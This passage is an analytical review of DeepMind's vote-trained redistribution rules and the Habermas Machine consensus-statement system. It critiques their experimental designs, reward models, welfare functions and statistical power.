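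For the last contest, against human referees, Koster and colleagues recruited 61 people who had played before. They trained them for up to an hour, with practice games against simulated players and feedback on how many votes they had won, and promised them £2 per vote. In games with a head on 10 coins and tails on 4, the AI's rule won 62.4% of the votes (63.3% in the preprint). The researchers delayed the AI's decisions by times they had recorded from people, so that players could not identify the human referee by speed. The human referees based payouts less on what players had put in than the AI did, and in particular gave too little to tails who contributed generously from their 4 coins.

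The human referees are a weaker benchmark than they may seem. They had three full practice games, while the AI trained on millions of simulated ones. At this endowment, the AI's rule also had no clear advantage over the liberal egalitarian formula. A human referee who applied that formula with a calculator might well have matched the AI.

### What the AI's rule pays for

The AI's rule broadly follows the liberal egalitarian rule, which pays players according to how much they give relative to their means. But it pays almost nothing until a player gives about half their endowment, when the payout begins to climb. Suppose the three tails have 2 coins each and give both, and the head gives 2 out of 10. The fund grows to 12.8 coins. The liberal egalitarian rule would return 0.8 coins to the head, and the AI's rule would return next to nothing.

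Koster and colleagues read this as a mixture of ideas from different parts of the political spectrum. The rule takes into account how much people started with, as the left might want, and is harsh on free riders, as the right might want. That describes the rule well enough, but the votes are no evidence that people endorse those ideas, because the players never heard the rule described. They voted based on their experience of playing under it.

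A threshold of about half could have resulted from training against a single opponent, liberal egalitarian. Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *HCMD-zero*, trained without a fixed opponent. They began with a random rule and had each group play two games under it, without telling the players that the rule was the same. One game went better than the other by chance, and the players voted for the one they preferred. They then trained a new rule on simulated versions of these players to win votes against copies of itself, had new groups play under it, and repeated the cycle seven times, with 1,656 people in all.

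Training again produced a rule that pays relative to means and returns nothing below a threshold, and it needed only about a quarter as many games. The rule won 54.3% of votes against liberal egalitarian, with a p-value just under 0.06, which narrowly misses the usual cut-off of 0.05 and is weak evidence of a win. But two training procedures with different starting points arrived at nearly the same rule, which makes it more likely that the threshold reflects how people play this game than a quirk of one training run. The two studies are not fully independent, though, because they used the same kind of network and the same game.

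### Three tails can outvote one head

Koster and colleagues acknowledge that an AI that learns to win votes may learn to please the larger group at the expense of the smaller, a problem they call the "tyranny of the majority". They reply that the endowments resemble real incomes, where the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged, so in this game the majority also had the stronger claim to help. They accept that the method, if used more generally, could favour a majority over a minority, as real elections can. One remedy would be to write protections into the training score, much as laws protect minorities. In the preprint they add that there are no straightforward solutions.

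In the experiment with self-interested simulated players, however, the resulting rule did favour the three tails over the head, and it lost the vote. The head, a minority of one, was protected because it could keep coins that the tails needed. An AI trained only on votes would gain nothing by sparing a minority without that power.

Writing protections into the score would also require somebody to decide whom to protect and how much. That would bring back a problem the method was supposed to remove, since Koster and colleagues present voting as a way to relieve AI researchers, who may be biased or unrepresentative, of choosing an objective. As Tacchetti and colleagues acknowledge, researchers already make similar choices when they decide whom to recruit and how to add up participants' preferences.

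Koster and colleagues also deny that their results support "AI government", in which machines make policy without human intervention. They see the method as a way to develop policies, with elected officials deciding which to carry out. In their account, researchers choose the rival rules and study the economic effects of the AI's proposals, and policymakers judge whether the proposals are safe and fair. That is a reasonable division of labour, but the experiment did not test it, and no player or official had the chance to reject the AI's rule after reading a description of it.

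In *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, published later in 2022, Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh objected to the name Democratic AI and called the work "essentially experimental economics coupled with machine learning". They compared it with several theories of democracy, and finding the most popular policy is not enough under any of them. The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought the people's main job was to choose leaders in competitive elections. Robert Dahl stressed the organisations through which groups make themselves heard. Habermas wanted the strength of arguments to decide, and expected people's preferences to change as they talked. Chantal Mouffe holds that politics always involves conflict and identity, and that some tensions should not be reconciled.

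The objection about changing preferences applies most directly to the game, because players voted on their experience without discussing it first. The training takes preferences as given, predicts them, and looks for a rule that fits them. Some of the original team came to agree with the objection. Tacchetti and colleagues, citing Sætra and colleagues, call training on votes "only a limited version of democracy" that overlooks deliberation and institutions. They hope language models will help people deliberate as well as vote. A comment in Communications of the ACM makes the same complaint about dilution against the 2024 mediator, which works with text instead of coins.

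### A shared pool, and a rule that players could understand

In a later study, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*, the team (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) gave four players a shared pool of 200 units. Each round, a rule allocated some of the pool to the players, who chose how much to return and kept the rest. The amount they returned grew by 40%, up to the pool's limit of 200. A pool that ran dry could not recover. The researchers trained the AI to maximise the players' total earnings instead of their votes, and gave it a memory.

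Equal shares usually emptied the pool, because players could keep everything and still receive more. Shares in proportion to what each player had last returned kept 60% of the pools going for all 40 rounds, but never with all four players still taking part. Anyone who returned nothing in one round got nothing from then on. The AI's rule also cut players off, but typically for one to five rounds, and then brought them back with a more generous offer. It shared more equally when the pool was full. It kept 65% of pools going, more than half of them with all four players still taking part, and players earned far more in total than under the proportional rule.

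The researchers then imitated the AI's policy with a simple formula. Each round, a fraction (R/200)²² of the handout goes out equally, where R is the size of the pool, and the rest goes out in proportion to past returns. Because the exponent is so high, little of the handout is shared equally until the pool is almost full. The equal portion is about a tenth when the pool is 90% full and about half when it is 97% full.

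In the final comparison, with 80 groups under each rule, players earned more in total under a retrained AI than under the formula, but their earnings were more equal under the formula. Players who had played under the formula rated it as fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play with it again. Choosing the rule with the higher total earnings would therefore have meant choosing the less popular one.

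However, some of the difference in popularity may be due to what players were told, not to the rules themselves. Players under the formula had read an explanation of how it worked, while players under the AI had read only that it aimed to earn them as much as possible. Each group also rated only the rule it had played under, whereas the voters in 2022 had chosen between two rules.

### What a vote in a game can show

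A player who votes for the worse referee may have to play four more rounds under it and earn less, whereas a person who rates a consensus statement 6 instead of 5 normally loses nothing. Players had also spent ten rounds under both options before voting, so they did not have to guess how a rule would affect them. Like rankings, votes don't require one person's scores to be comparable with another's.

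However, the votes don't show how much each player cared, and they mostly record self-interest. After voting, players answered seven questions about the two referees. The answer to "Which referee will lead to you individually doing better?" predicted the vote far better than any other, although the answers about fairness and about everyone doing better also predicted it. A 54% vote for a rule therefore means that roughly 54% of players thought they would earn more under it, which is useful to know when deciding how to share out money.

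The setting was also narrow. In DeepMind's announcement, Koster and colleagues call the study a proof of concept in "a simple game". The players were online workers in the UK and the US, earning up to £8 for 20 to 30 minutes. They received their wealth in the game at random, and people may feel differently about taking from someone who earned it. No group had more than one rich player, so the study did not test a poor minority facing a richer majority. Players did not know whether a referee was a person or a program, and Koster and colleagues concede that some might have preferred a human had they known.

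The greatest difference from the later work is what people were judging. Players in the investment game could see on the screen how many coins each rule had paid, whereas someone reading a statement on speed limits has no such number and has to decide whether they can accept the wording.

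## The 2022 rating experiments: how the model was trained and what participants preferred

The consensus study had no countable outcome, such as coins, so Bakker and colleagues asked people how much they agreed with each statement. They trained the model on ratings from one set of people, and other people then rated the finished system.

### Questions, people and ratings

The researchers first wrote 152 questions about British politics, most of them beginning "Should we" or "Should the government". They gave Chinchilla ten of these at a time, had it write another, and kept the result if it was not a duplicate. Once they had 3,500 questions, they read through them and removed those that seemed likely to draw out extremist views or discriminatory language. This removed about one question in six and left 2,922. The precaution makes sense when strangers are paid to write and rate political opinions,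 but it probably also removed some of the subjects on which people disagree most.

The researchers also wanted to know whether the model would learn a general skill or only what British people like to hear on familiar subjects, so they sorted the questions by topic. A program turned each question into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and a clustering algorithm grouped similar questions into 125 topics. One topic had 25 questions about taxing food, including "Should there be a tax on junk food?" The researchers kept 14 whole topics, containing 302 questions, out of training. They used 2,320 questions from the other 111 topics for training and saved 300 to test the model on new questions similar to those it had trained on.

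They recruited 3,211 people in the UK through a crowd-working site and put them into 746 groups of four or five. A session lasted 45 minutes to an hour and covered four questions. For each question, a participant did the following:

1. Rated the position statement, before seeing anyone else's view.
2. Wrote an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
3. Read the statements that the model had written from the group's opinions, in random order, and rated each one for agreement and for quality.
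4. Rated them all a second time.

In the main test each question came with eight statements, so a participant gave 32 ratings per question and 128 in the session, and also wrote four opinions. The second round of ratings let the researchers check whether people gave roughly the same answers twice, and they dropped about a third of the participants for being too inconsistent. A check like this excludes people who click at random, but it may also exclude people who are undecided, so the remaining ratings probably come from people with somewhat firmer views than the average participant.

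The training ratings came from 1,524 people. DeepMind recruited new people for every session, so nobody who judged the finished system had helped train it. It paid participants £15 an hour on average, and the whole study cost about £46,000.

### Training the writer and the reward model

At first there were no ratings to learn from, so plain Chinchilla wrote statements from a prompt, initially without examples and then with three. For each question it wrote two statements from all five opinions, two from four of them and two from three. Participants rated all six without being told that some statements left out their opinions. The researchers left opinions out to give the model practice with different numbers of opinions, but this also let them test whether a person's opinion affected the result.

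Bakker and colleagues then used the quality ratings and the agreement ratings to train two different models. For the writing model, they fine-tuned Chinchilla on the statements with a high average quality rating. The cut-off was 6 out of 7 according to the paper's main text and 5 according to its appendix. They ignored the agreement ratings at this stage because they wanted drafts that were well written but took different positions. If most participants favoured a ban on single-use plastics, for example, most of the plastics statements that won high agreement would have supported a ban. A model trained only on high-agreement statements would have learned to support a ban for any group. Its drafts would then all have taken the same position, leaving the reward model with nothing to choose between.

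The researchers also considered paying skilled people to write consensus statements for the model to imitate. They were wary of this because earlier work on summarising had found that a model trained this way learns to reproduce weak examples as well as good ones.

The reward model is another copy of Chinchilla, with an extra final layer that turns its output into a single number. Its input is the question, one person's opinion and one statement. In slides for a talk at MIT in February 2023, Bakker and colleagues give an example with two texts on banning single-use plastics. One supports a ban because plastic comes from oil. The other opposes a ban but would allow only plastics made from renewable materials. The pair has a positive score on the slide, presumably because both writers want to move away from oil, which a program that only compared their yes or no answers would miss.

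To train the reward model, the researchers turned each participant's six agreement ratings into 15 pairs and discarded the ties. The model then learned to predict which statement in a pair the participant had rated higher:

$$P(\text{prefers statement 1 to statement 2}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Here r₁ and r₂ are the model's scores for the two statements, given the same opinion. If the scores differ by 1, the model predicts a 73% chance that the person prefers the higher-scoring statement, and if they differ by 2, an 88% chance. The simulated players in the investment game voted according to the same kind of curve.

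Because the pairs leave out how strongly people feel, the scores don't measure it well. If people with a certain opinion nearly always rate one statement a single point above another, the model will learn a wide gap between the two scores because the preference is easy to predict. If half of these people instead rate the first statement five points higher and the other half rate the second one point higher, the model will learn no gap. The welfare formula uses the scores as measures of how strongly people agree, but they reflect how predictable a preference is at least as much as how strong it is.

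The training also never compares one person's ratings with another's, so it determines the difference between two scores for the same opinion but not their overall level. Adding 3 to all of one person's scores would not affect a ranking by mean score, because every draft's mean would rise by the same amount, but it could affect a ranking by lowest score, because it might change whose score is lowest.

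Because the reward model takes only one opinion at a time as input, it works for a group of any size, but it can't predict that a person might compromise after learning what the others think. Only the writing model receives all the opinions together.

The finished system writes 16 drafts, scores each one for each member of the group, and keeps the draft with the highest mean score. For a group of five, that takes 80 predictions. Bakker and colleagues chose this reranking method over training the writing model on the reward model's scores because it let them change the welfare function when generating statements, and because other researchers had found that it worked at least as well. While collecting training data, they varied the inequality setting α at random so that participants would rate statements picked under a range of rules.

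The researchers then repeated the whole process, with the fine-tuned model writing the drafts and the reward model picking which ones people would rate. After this second round, they stopped training and tested the model. DeepMind did not release the code or the data, so outsiders can't rerun the analysis or look for patterns the paper leaves out. The data from the 2024 study are public.

### What each step of the training added

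For the main test, 530 people in groups of five rated statements on the 300 saved questions. The statements came from four systems, each of which adds one thing to the system before it:

| System | What it adds | Gain in agreement over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without examples | | |
| Prompt with three examples | Examples | 0.05 (p = 0.34) |
| Fine-tuned model, one draft | Training on well-written statements | 0.40 (p < 0.001) |
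| Fine-tuned model, best of 16 drafts | Choice by the reward model | 0.12 (p = 0.011) |

Each system wrote two statements per question. The full system, with fine-tuning and reranking, won more than 70% of the time against either of the prompted models. It also won when statements were compared by the lowest rating in the group, although it picks its drafts by the mean rating. Using the median instead of the mean led to the same conclusions.

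The comparison in the last row of the table tests the idea behind the study, that predicting each person's agreement and combining the predictions helps to find a statement the group will accept. Both systems use the same fine-tuned writing model, but one shows people its first draft and the other writes 16 drafts and chooses one. Choosing helped a little. The gains in the table are coefficients from a logistic regression, which normally measure changes in the logarithm of the odds. On that reading, if a person had an even chance of rating the single draft above some point on the scale, the gain of 0.12 from choosing would raise that chance to about 53%. Fine-tuning on well-written statements, with a gain of 0.40, would raise an even chance to about 60%. Most of the improvement over plain prompting therefore came from fine-tuning, which did not take agreement into account.

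These modest individual gains are consistent with a 70% win rate. A group's average over five people and two statements is much less noisy than one person's rating, so the same difference between systems leads to a win more often.

The limits of reranking are unsurprising. If the quality of a group's 16 drafts follows a bell curve, the best draft is on average about 1.8 standard deviations better than a typical one. The system gets that full gain only if the reward model predicts people's ratings perfectly. If its predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the real ratings, the gain halves. Drafts written by one model from the same few opinions may also differ little in quality, which would make each standard deviation a small improvement. More drafts help only slowly, since the best of 100 would be about 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical one.

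Blair and Larson found no clear benefit from more drafts when they ran the Habermas Machine's method on Gemma 2, a small Google model. They tried between 1 and 50 drafts and scored the results automatically, where lower scores meant a better fit for the participants. The average score was 15.5 with one draft and 15.6 with 50, and rose as high as 19.6 in between. No people rated those statements, though, so this is weak evidence about a reward model trained on thousands of human ratings.

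In 2024, however, Tessler and colleagues removed parts of the Habermas Machine one at a time and found that the simulated election, meaning the reward model together with the voting rule, contributed most to people's endorsement of the statements. The results may differ because the later reward model learned from participants' rankings of the statements, whereas the 2022 model had to infer preferences from ratings, many of which must have been tied. The choice of voting rule is a less likely explanation, because Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference between welfare functions.

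### When the group was divided

On about half the questions, everyone in the group was on the same side of the position statement before the model wrote anything, so a consensus statement was easy to write. On the divisive questions, 65.6% of the full system's statements (interval 61.9% to 69.3%) were less divisive than the position statement.

Bakker and colleagues also counted how often a divided group reached unanimity, meaning that every member at least somewhat agreed with a statement. This happened in 40.8% of the divided rounds with the full system (interval 35.4% to 46.2%) and in 33.8% with plain prompting. The paper's intervals for the two overlap, so the improvement is uncertain on this measure, which comes closest to what most people mean by consensus. The overlap doesn't show that the systems are equal, because the same people rated both and a direct comparison of the pairs could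 still detect a difference.

Plain prompting, with no training for the task, got a third of the divided groups to agree, which suggests that many of the divisions were shallow. Someone who rejects "We should lower the speed limit on roads" may be quite happy with a paragraph about better enforcement near schools, because a paragraph doesn't have to make people take a side the way the position statement does.

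The 40.8% figure also slightly overstates how well the system would do in practice. The paper counts rounds in which everyone agreed with at least one of the system's two statements, whereas a real group would normally get only one statement. The slides of Bakker and colleagues present the figure as the share of statements that won unanimous agreement, which is a stronger claim than the paper makes.

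In the group that considered whether to ban smoking in the home, the statement opposed a ban, and everyone agreed with it except the member who wanted smoking banned everywhere. The statement did support a ban in public places, but this was a small concession from the other three, because smoking in enclosed public places has been illegal throughout the UK since 2007.

The smoking statement's mean rating was 5.5, so it might still have beaten another system's statement in a comparison. Bakker and colleagues warn that somebody could present such a statement as unanimous, or use it to justify an action the group never supported. A reader who saw only the statement could not tell that one of the four group members disagreed with it.

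### Against the group's own opinions

In a separate test, Bakker and colleagues compared the system's statements with opinions written by people. They used groups of four, with 189 participants on familiar topics and 186 on topics the model had not trained on. Each participant rated three of the system's statements and the three opinions written by the other members, without knowing who wrote which opinion. On familiar topics, participants gave the statements a higher average rating than the opinions 78% of the time. When the researchers compared each participant's favourite statement with their favourite opinion, participants preferred the statement 65% of the time (interval 61% to 69%).

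This comparison is weak because the model had an easy advantage. It was trying to find agreement and had read the participant's opinion first. The other members had not seen that opinion and were only answering a question about what they thought.

The human opinions had one advantage, however, because each participant could pick a different favourite from the other three members' opinions, and one of those may well have matched their own view. The system's statement had to suit the whole group. Even so, participants usually preferred it to their favourite of the three opinions. About a third of the time, they preferred another member's unedited opinion to anything the system had written for the group.

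The win rate was 66% on more divisive questions (interval 61% to 71%) and 63% on less divisive ones (57% to 69%). These intervals largely overlap, so the data don't establish a larger preference on divisive questions, although Bakker and colleagues describe one. The test didn't compare the model with a human writer doing the same job. Tessler and colleagues made that comparison in 2024 by having people act as mediators.

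### Did a person's opinion make a difference?

A system could win all these comparisons while ignoring the group's opinions. It might have learned that British participants like moderate, sensible paragraphs that call for education and better enforcement, and written one every time. Bakker and colleagues could test for this using the statements that silently left out one or two members' opinions. If the model only writes generally popular text, the members whose opinions were left out should like these statements as much as everyone else does.

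Participants whose opinions were not in the model's input agreed with the statement 0.47 points less on the seven-point scale than those whose opinions were (interval 0.21 to 0.73). They rated its quality, meaning how well it was written, only 0.10 points lower, and the interval for that difference includes zero (−0.05 to 0.25).

This is the best-designed test in the study. Both sets of people read the same text on the same question in the same group, so differences in style or subject can't explain the result. It shows that the model uses the particular opinions it is given.

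How much the model uses participants' opinions is harder to say. Being left out lowered a person's agreement by an average of 0.47 points, about half the distance between "somewhat agree" and "agree". That is a fairly small effect, which could mean that most of the agreement came from other things, such as cautious wording or views the whole group shared from the start. But people who were left out often had someone else in the group making a similar case, especially on the half of the questions that weren't divisive, so the model would have taken account of their view without reading their opinion. For a person whose view nobody else held, the effect of being left out may have been much larger than the average.

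The test also covers only people whose opinions the model never saw, so it doesn't show that the model gives equal weight to the opinions it does see. In the smoking example, the person who wanted a complete ban would have gotten little of what they wanted even if all four opinions had been in the prompt.

### New topics and a much smaller model

The 300 test questions came from topics the model had trained on, so it could have learned what British raters tend to like on a topic such as food taxes and repeated it. To rule this out, Bakker and colleagues ran the tests again with questions from the 14 topics they had kept out of training. Another 267 people, in groups of four, compared the four systems, and the full system beat the others at about the same rates as before.

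Participants' favourite statement beat their favourite opinion from the other group members 59.5% of the time on new topics, compared with 65% on familiar ones. The researchers report no apparent loss of performance, but the drop is about twice its standard error, which is roughly where statisticians usually start to take a difference seriously. The system probably performs worse on new topics, at least when people compare its statements with an opinion they already like. Its statements still win more often than not, so most of what it learned carries over.

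The researchers also repeated the training with a model of 1.4 billion parameters, one-fiftieth the size of Chinchilla. When 224 people compared the results, the small fine-tuned model beat the large model that had only a prompt. The large fine-tuned model was only slightly better than the small one, whereas size mattered a great deal when the models had only a prompt. OpenAI had seen much the same pattern with its 1.3-billion-parameter model.

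In their slides, Bakker and colleagues put this result under the heading "Can this work be done in academia?" A university laboratory could afford to train a model of that size, but the small model had learned from statements that the 70-billion-parameter model had written and that DeepMind had paid people to rate. A laboratory without that data would have needed a strong model to write the first examples. That is no longer much of an obstacle, since anyone can download models far stronger than Chinchilla.

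The 70% win rate is out of date as a guide to whether fine-tuning is worthwhile, because the fine-tuned model was compared with a 2022 model that had seen at most three examples. A current model with a careful prompt would be much harder to beat. Newer models don't solve every problem in the 2022 work, however. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions from Americans on each of two questions, one about tariffs and the other about how AI is changing people's lives. Every model tested represented participants who said they held a minority view less well than it represented everyone else.

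### Fluent writing, similar raters and unchecked facts

The full system's statements also received more "excellent" ratings for quality than the other systems' statements. Bakker and colleagues admit that they don't know exactly why people preferred the full system's statements, and that these may simply be more sensible or better written. People may agree more readily with something that reads well, or they may call a text well written because they agree with it.

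In the test with the missing opinions, the people left out gave similar quality ratings but agreed less, so something beyond good prose must account for that half-point gap in agreement. The comparisons between systems have no such control, so better prose may explain some unknown share of the wins over plain prompting. Good prose benefits a group that wants a text it can endorse, but it isn't evidence that the system found common ground a worse writer would have missed.

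One articulate participant can also shape the result through their writing, as happened with the statement on house prices. The reward model may add to the problem, because it has much less to go on when a participant types ten words than when one types 200. Tessler and colleagues point out that if a reward model mispredicts the preferences of people who struggle to express themselves, or who write in non-standard English, the outcome will favour everyone else, however fair the voting rule is. They suggest showing people the model's predictions of their preferences, which the 2022 participants never saw, and letting them correct the mistakes.

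All the participants lived in the UK and worked through the same crowd-working platform, and Bakker and colleagues suspect that they were alike enough to agree with most statements from the start. The system's advantage showed mainly at the upper end of the agreement scale, so it was better at turning "agree" into "strongly agree" than at winning over people who disagreed. This is less impressive than the win rates suggest. The system also won comparisons based on the group's lowest rating, so it did something for dissenters too, but a win rate does not measure how much.

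Tessler and colleagues recruited their 2024 training participants in a similar way. They report that this sample was reasonably close to the UK population, except that it had too few people over 65, and that the system did equally well with a demographically representative group. This makes the 2022 sample less of a concern for the UK, but it doesn't show how well the method would work in a country with more polarised politics.

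Nobody systematically checked whether the statements were true. Bakker and colleagues read some of them and found them broadly accurate, but they had not trained the model to get facts right. One participant in the speed-limit group wrote that driving faster barely shortens journeys. If everyone in a group shares a belief like that and it is false, a statement that repeats it will still get high ratings from all of them. The 2024 system did not address this problem either, which Tessler and colleagues describe as a deliberate choice to focus on combining opinions fairly. Citizens' assemblies usually address it before drafting begins, by having members hear from experts who disagree with one another.

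## Does the choice of welfare function matter? A null result and later tests

The main results of the 2022 study all come from the utilitarian rule, which keeps the draft with the highest mean predicted score. Bakker and colleagues designed the reranking step to accept other rules, and they tested two in an appendix. Using the same writing and reward models, they selected statements by the mean of the predicted scores, by their product (the Nash rule) and by the lowest score (the Rawlsian rule). Groups rated the selected statements, and the researchers calculated the mean, product and minimum of each statement's ratings. If the rules work, the statements chosen by each rule should score highest on that rule's measure. The Rawlsian statements, for example, should have the highest minimum rating.

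No rule's picks won on the measure that rule maximizes. In eight of the nine comparisons (three pairs of rules on three measures), the interval for the win rate included 50%. In the ninth, the utilitarian picks had higher minimum ratings than the Rawlsian picks, the opposite of what the rules are designed to produce. That reversal is weak evidence, because nine independent comparisons would produce at least one false alarm 37% of the time even if the rules made no difference. These nine share the same ratings, which makes a false alarm less likely, but the risk is still well above 5%.

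### How large a difference could the test have found?

Bakker and colleagues conclude that they cannot say, from these results alone, that different welfare functions lead to different behaviour. The test was also too small to show that the choice makes no difference. They do not report how many people took part in it, but their evaluations had a total of 1,687 participants, and the other tests account for 1,396. That leaves 291 people, or perhaps 60 to 70 groups with four questions each. A win rate from so few rounds is uncertain by about six percentage points in each direction.

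The true difference was probably smaller than that. The full system beat a single unselected draft from the same writing model about 59% of the time, so choosing among drafts raised the win rate about nine points above 50%. Changing the rule affects only part of this gain, because the mean and the minimum tend to rise together. If five people's scores for a draft were independent draws from the same bell curve, the mean and the minimum would still have a correlation of 0.67. The draft with the highest minimum would then achieve about two-thirds of the possible gain in the mean, and the utilitarian pick would beat it on the mean in only about 53% of rounds. Detecting that reliably would take about 2,200 rounds, or 2,700 people. This rough calculation suggests that the researchers would probably have found no difference even if the rules do differ.

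They also excluded 523 of the 1,687 evaluation participants because their two ratings of the same statement were too inconsistent. This leaves an average of three or four usable raters in a group of five, so the lowest of their ratings may not be the lowest in the group.

### Why the three rules might give the same result

Bakker and colleagues suspect that the utilitarian rule already helps the dissenter. In their main test, the statements chosen with it raised the lowest rating in the group as well as the mean. The seven-point scale makes this likely, because four people who rate a statement 6 can each go up by only one point, while a fifth who rates it 2 can go up by five.

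For example, in the group that discussed smoking in the home, the full system's statement opposed a ban, and the four members rated it 5, 7, 3 and 7. A single draft from the fine-tuned model supported a ban where children are present and got 4, 6, 2 and 4. A statement from the model given only a prompt with examples supported a complete ban and got 2, 3, 6 and 3. The first statement has the highest mean, product and minimum, so all three rules choose it. The researchers could find out how common this is without new participants by counting how often the three rules select the same draft from the same sixteen.

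The drafts may also have been too similar for the rule to matter. The 1,028 reliable training participants should have produced about 49,000 pairs of rated statements in the portion set aside for training the reward model. The researchers discarded pairs that a participant had rated equally or only one point apart, which left 10,434. So in roughly four pairs out of five, the participant rated the two statements within a point of each other. A fair test of the rules might need deliberately different drafts, for instance by having the model write some from only the minority's opinions.

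Errors in the reward model probably hurt the Rawlsian rule most. Averaging five predictions partly cancels their errors, and if the errors are independent, the mean is off by less than half as much as a single prediction. The Rawlsian rule uses only the lowest prediction, which is often lowest because the model has guessed too low. That could produce the reversal in the ninth comparison. Researchers could remove the reward model from the test by selecting statements with participants' real ratings. Since everyone rates each statement twice, they could select with the first ratings and compare the results on the second.

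Finally, the groups may have disagreed too little for the choice of welfare function to matter. When everyone in a group leans the same way, as happened on about half the questions in the main test, the Rawlsian rule has no strong dissenter to protect. Bakker and colleagues do not break down the welfare-function test by how divided the groups were. A better test would recruit people from opposite sides of each question.

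An experiment in which each group rates all sixteen drafts could separate all these explanations. Rating each draft twice for agreement would take 32 ratings per question, the same number that participants gave in the main test. The ratings would show how much the drafts differ, which draft each rule would choose with perfect information, and how often the reward model leads that rule to choose a different one.

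### Scores with no common zero

Another possible explanation, which Bakker and colleagues do not discuss, is that the overall level of each person's scores is arbitrary. This is an inference from how they trained the reward model. The training fixes only the gaps between one person's scores, so if r(o, s) is the score for a person with opinion o and a statement s, then r(o, s) + c(o) fits the training data equally well, whatever number c(o) is for each opinion.

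To see what this can do, take the statements A, B and C from the theory section and add 3 to all of the fifth person's scores:

| Statement | Five people's scores after the shift | Mean | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 7, 7, 7, 4 | 6.40 | 6.26 | 4 |
| B | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6 |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5, 7 | 5.40 | 5.35 | 5 |

The utilitarian rule still picks A, but the Nash rule switches from B to A and the Rawlsian rule from C to B. Nobody's preferences have changed, and the reward model would have predicted every comparison in its training data equally well.

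If a large shift puts all of one person's scores far below everyone else's, that person always has the lowest score, so the Rawlsian rule picks their favourite draft. If the shift puts the scores far above, the rule ignores that person. Negative scores would also distort the Nash rule, because two of them multiply to a positive number. Bakker and colleagues do not describe any rescaling that would prevent these problems.

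The economists Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers showed in 1977 that if we can compare people's gains and losses but not their levels of welfare, adding up the scores is the only method that meets a standard set of conditions. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) reviews such results and notes that the choice of formula is fairly limited and depends mostly on which comparisons between people make sense.

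But the shifts cannot explain the whole null result. If they had been large, the Rawlsian rule would have picked drafts to suit one arbitrary member of each group, and its picks should have done clearly worse on the mean than the utilitarian picks. They did not, so either the shifts were modest or the drafts were so similar that it hardly mattered which one was picked. The same network scores everybody, which may keep the levels roughly comparable, but nothing in the training ensures this.

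The researchers could check by comparing each person's average predicted score with the average rating that person gave. They could also avoid the problem by training the model to predict the ratings directly, which they had already collected. Subtracting each person's average score over the sixteen drafts would be simpler, but it would make a person who dislikes all the drafts look the same as one who likes them all.

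### From scores to votes

Rankings avoid this problem, because adding a constant to all of one person's scores doesn't change their order. The switch to ranked voting in 2024 therefore removed it, although Tessler and colleagues give other reasons for the switch. They cite protection against near-identical drafts, and fairness, since every participant's vote has equal weight in the simulated election. In their 2026 essay, they concede that welfare functions are computationally simpler. But they have doubts about comparing strength of feeling, and they value having an explicit rule that designers can adjust, for example to give a minority more weight.

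*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls the reward model's output a "will matrix", with one score for each pair of a person and a statement. The Habermas Machine infers this matrix from people's written opinions, while other systems ask people for their scores. In 2024 Tessler and colleagues changed both how they trained the model that predicts the scores and how they combined the scores, so comparing the 2022 and 2024 systems can't show which change mattered.

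Their ablations do not show whether the choice of welfare function matters either. They designed the ablations to measure the importance of the reward model and of fine-tuning, and collected three datasets for these and other tests from 1,692 people in 349 groups. The simulated election contributed most to endorsement, which is good evidence that selecting drafts by predicted preferences helps, but does not show that the Schulze method selects better drafts than a simple mean would.

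Participants in the 2024 study rated and ranked the statements they saw, so outside researchers could use the public data to apply the mean, the minimum and the Schulze method to people's real judgements and count how often the winner changes. The groups were also more divided than in 2022, with some initial disagreement in 77% of the rounds.

Other designs now use voting too. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) has a "jury" of personalised reward models vote to choose among an AI system's possible outputs, and updates the jury as people's values change to keep the system from locking in the norms of the time it was trained.

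### Choosing the words instead of the draft

Any welfare function applied to finished statements can only choose among those the model has written, so Blair and Larson apply it word by word instead. They represent each participant with a language model that has that person's opinion in its prompt, and take the probability it gives to the next word as a measure of how much the person would like that word.

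Blair and Larson illustrate this with two people, one who wants solar power and one who wants nuclear. After "We should", both people's models give "invest in clean energy" a probability of 0.7. The solar supporter's model gives "go nuclear" 0.2, and the nuclear supporter's gives it 0.6. The clean-energy opening can continue "with a diverse portfolio" (0.8 for the solar supporter, 0.9 for the nuclear supporter) or "prioritizing solar" (0.7 and 0.2). Multiplying the probabilities gives the diverse-portfolio statement 0.56 and 0.63, and the solar statement 0.49 and 0.14. The diverse-portfolio statement has the highest minimum, mean and product, so here too the choice of rule makes no difference.

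They use two notions of fairness. One, the "ex-ante core", applies when the system may pick a statement by lottery. A lottery is in this core if no subgroup could do better by taking its proportional share of the probability and assigning it to statements of its own choice. Suppose four people want only statement X and one wants only statement Y. The fifth person's share is 20%, so the lottery must publish Y at least 20% of the time. The lottery that maximises the product of everyone's expected benefits publishes X 80% of the time and Y 20%. The utilitarian rule would always publish X, which gives the fifth person a justified complaint.

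In a simulation with 81 possible statements, Blair and Larson made the simulated people's preferences more and more extreme. The lottery never gave any subgroup reason to object, while the utilitarian choice gave some subgroups increasingly strong reason to. So the rule can matter a great deal when people are sharply divided, which fits the suspicion that the groups in 2022 agreed too much for the rules to produce different results.

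In real text, however, there are far too many possible statements to list. Blair and Larson suggest building statements from larger blocks of words, but then the guarantee covers only the statements those blocks can make, and they prove that these can be arbitrarily worse than the best statement left out. A lottery is also an odd way to write a consensus statement, since one time in five it would publish a text that four out of five people reject.

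For a single statement, they use the Rawlsian rule and search for the best text in two ways. Beam search keeps the four most promising unfinished statements, extends each by possible next words, and again keeps the best four. Finite lookahead tries every short continuation before committing to the next word.

Blair and Larson scored each statement by how unlikely it was according to the model that represents the least satisfied participant, with 1 as the best possible score. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, both wrote and scored the statements, on three questions from the 2024 data. Beam search averaged 2.87 and lookahead 4.18, compared with 6.35 for picking the best of four drafts and 9.67 for a version of the Habermas Machine running on the same model.

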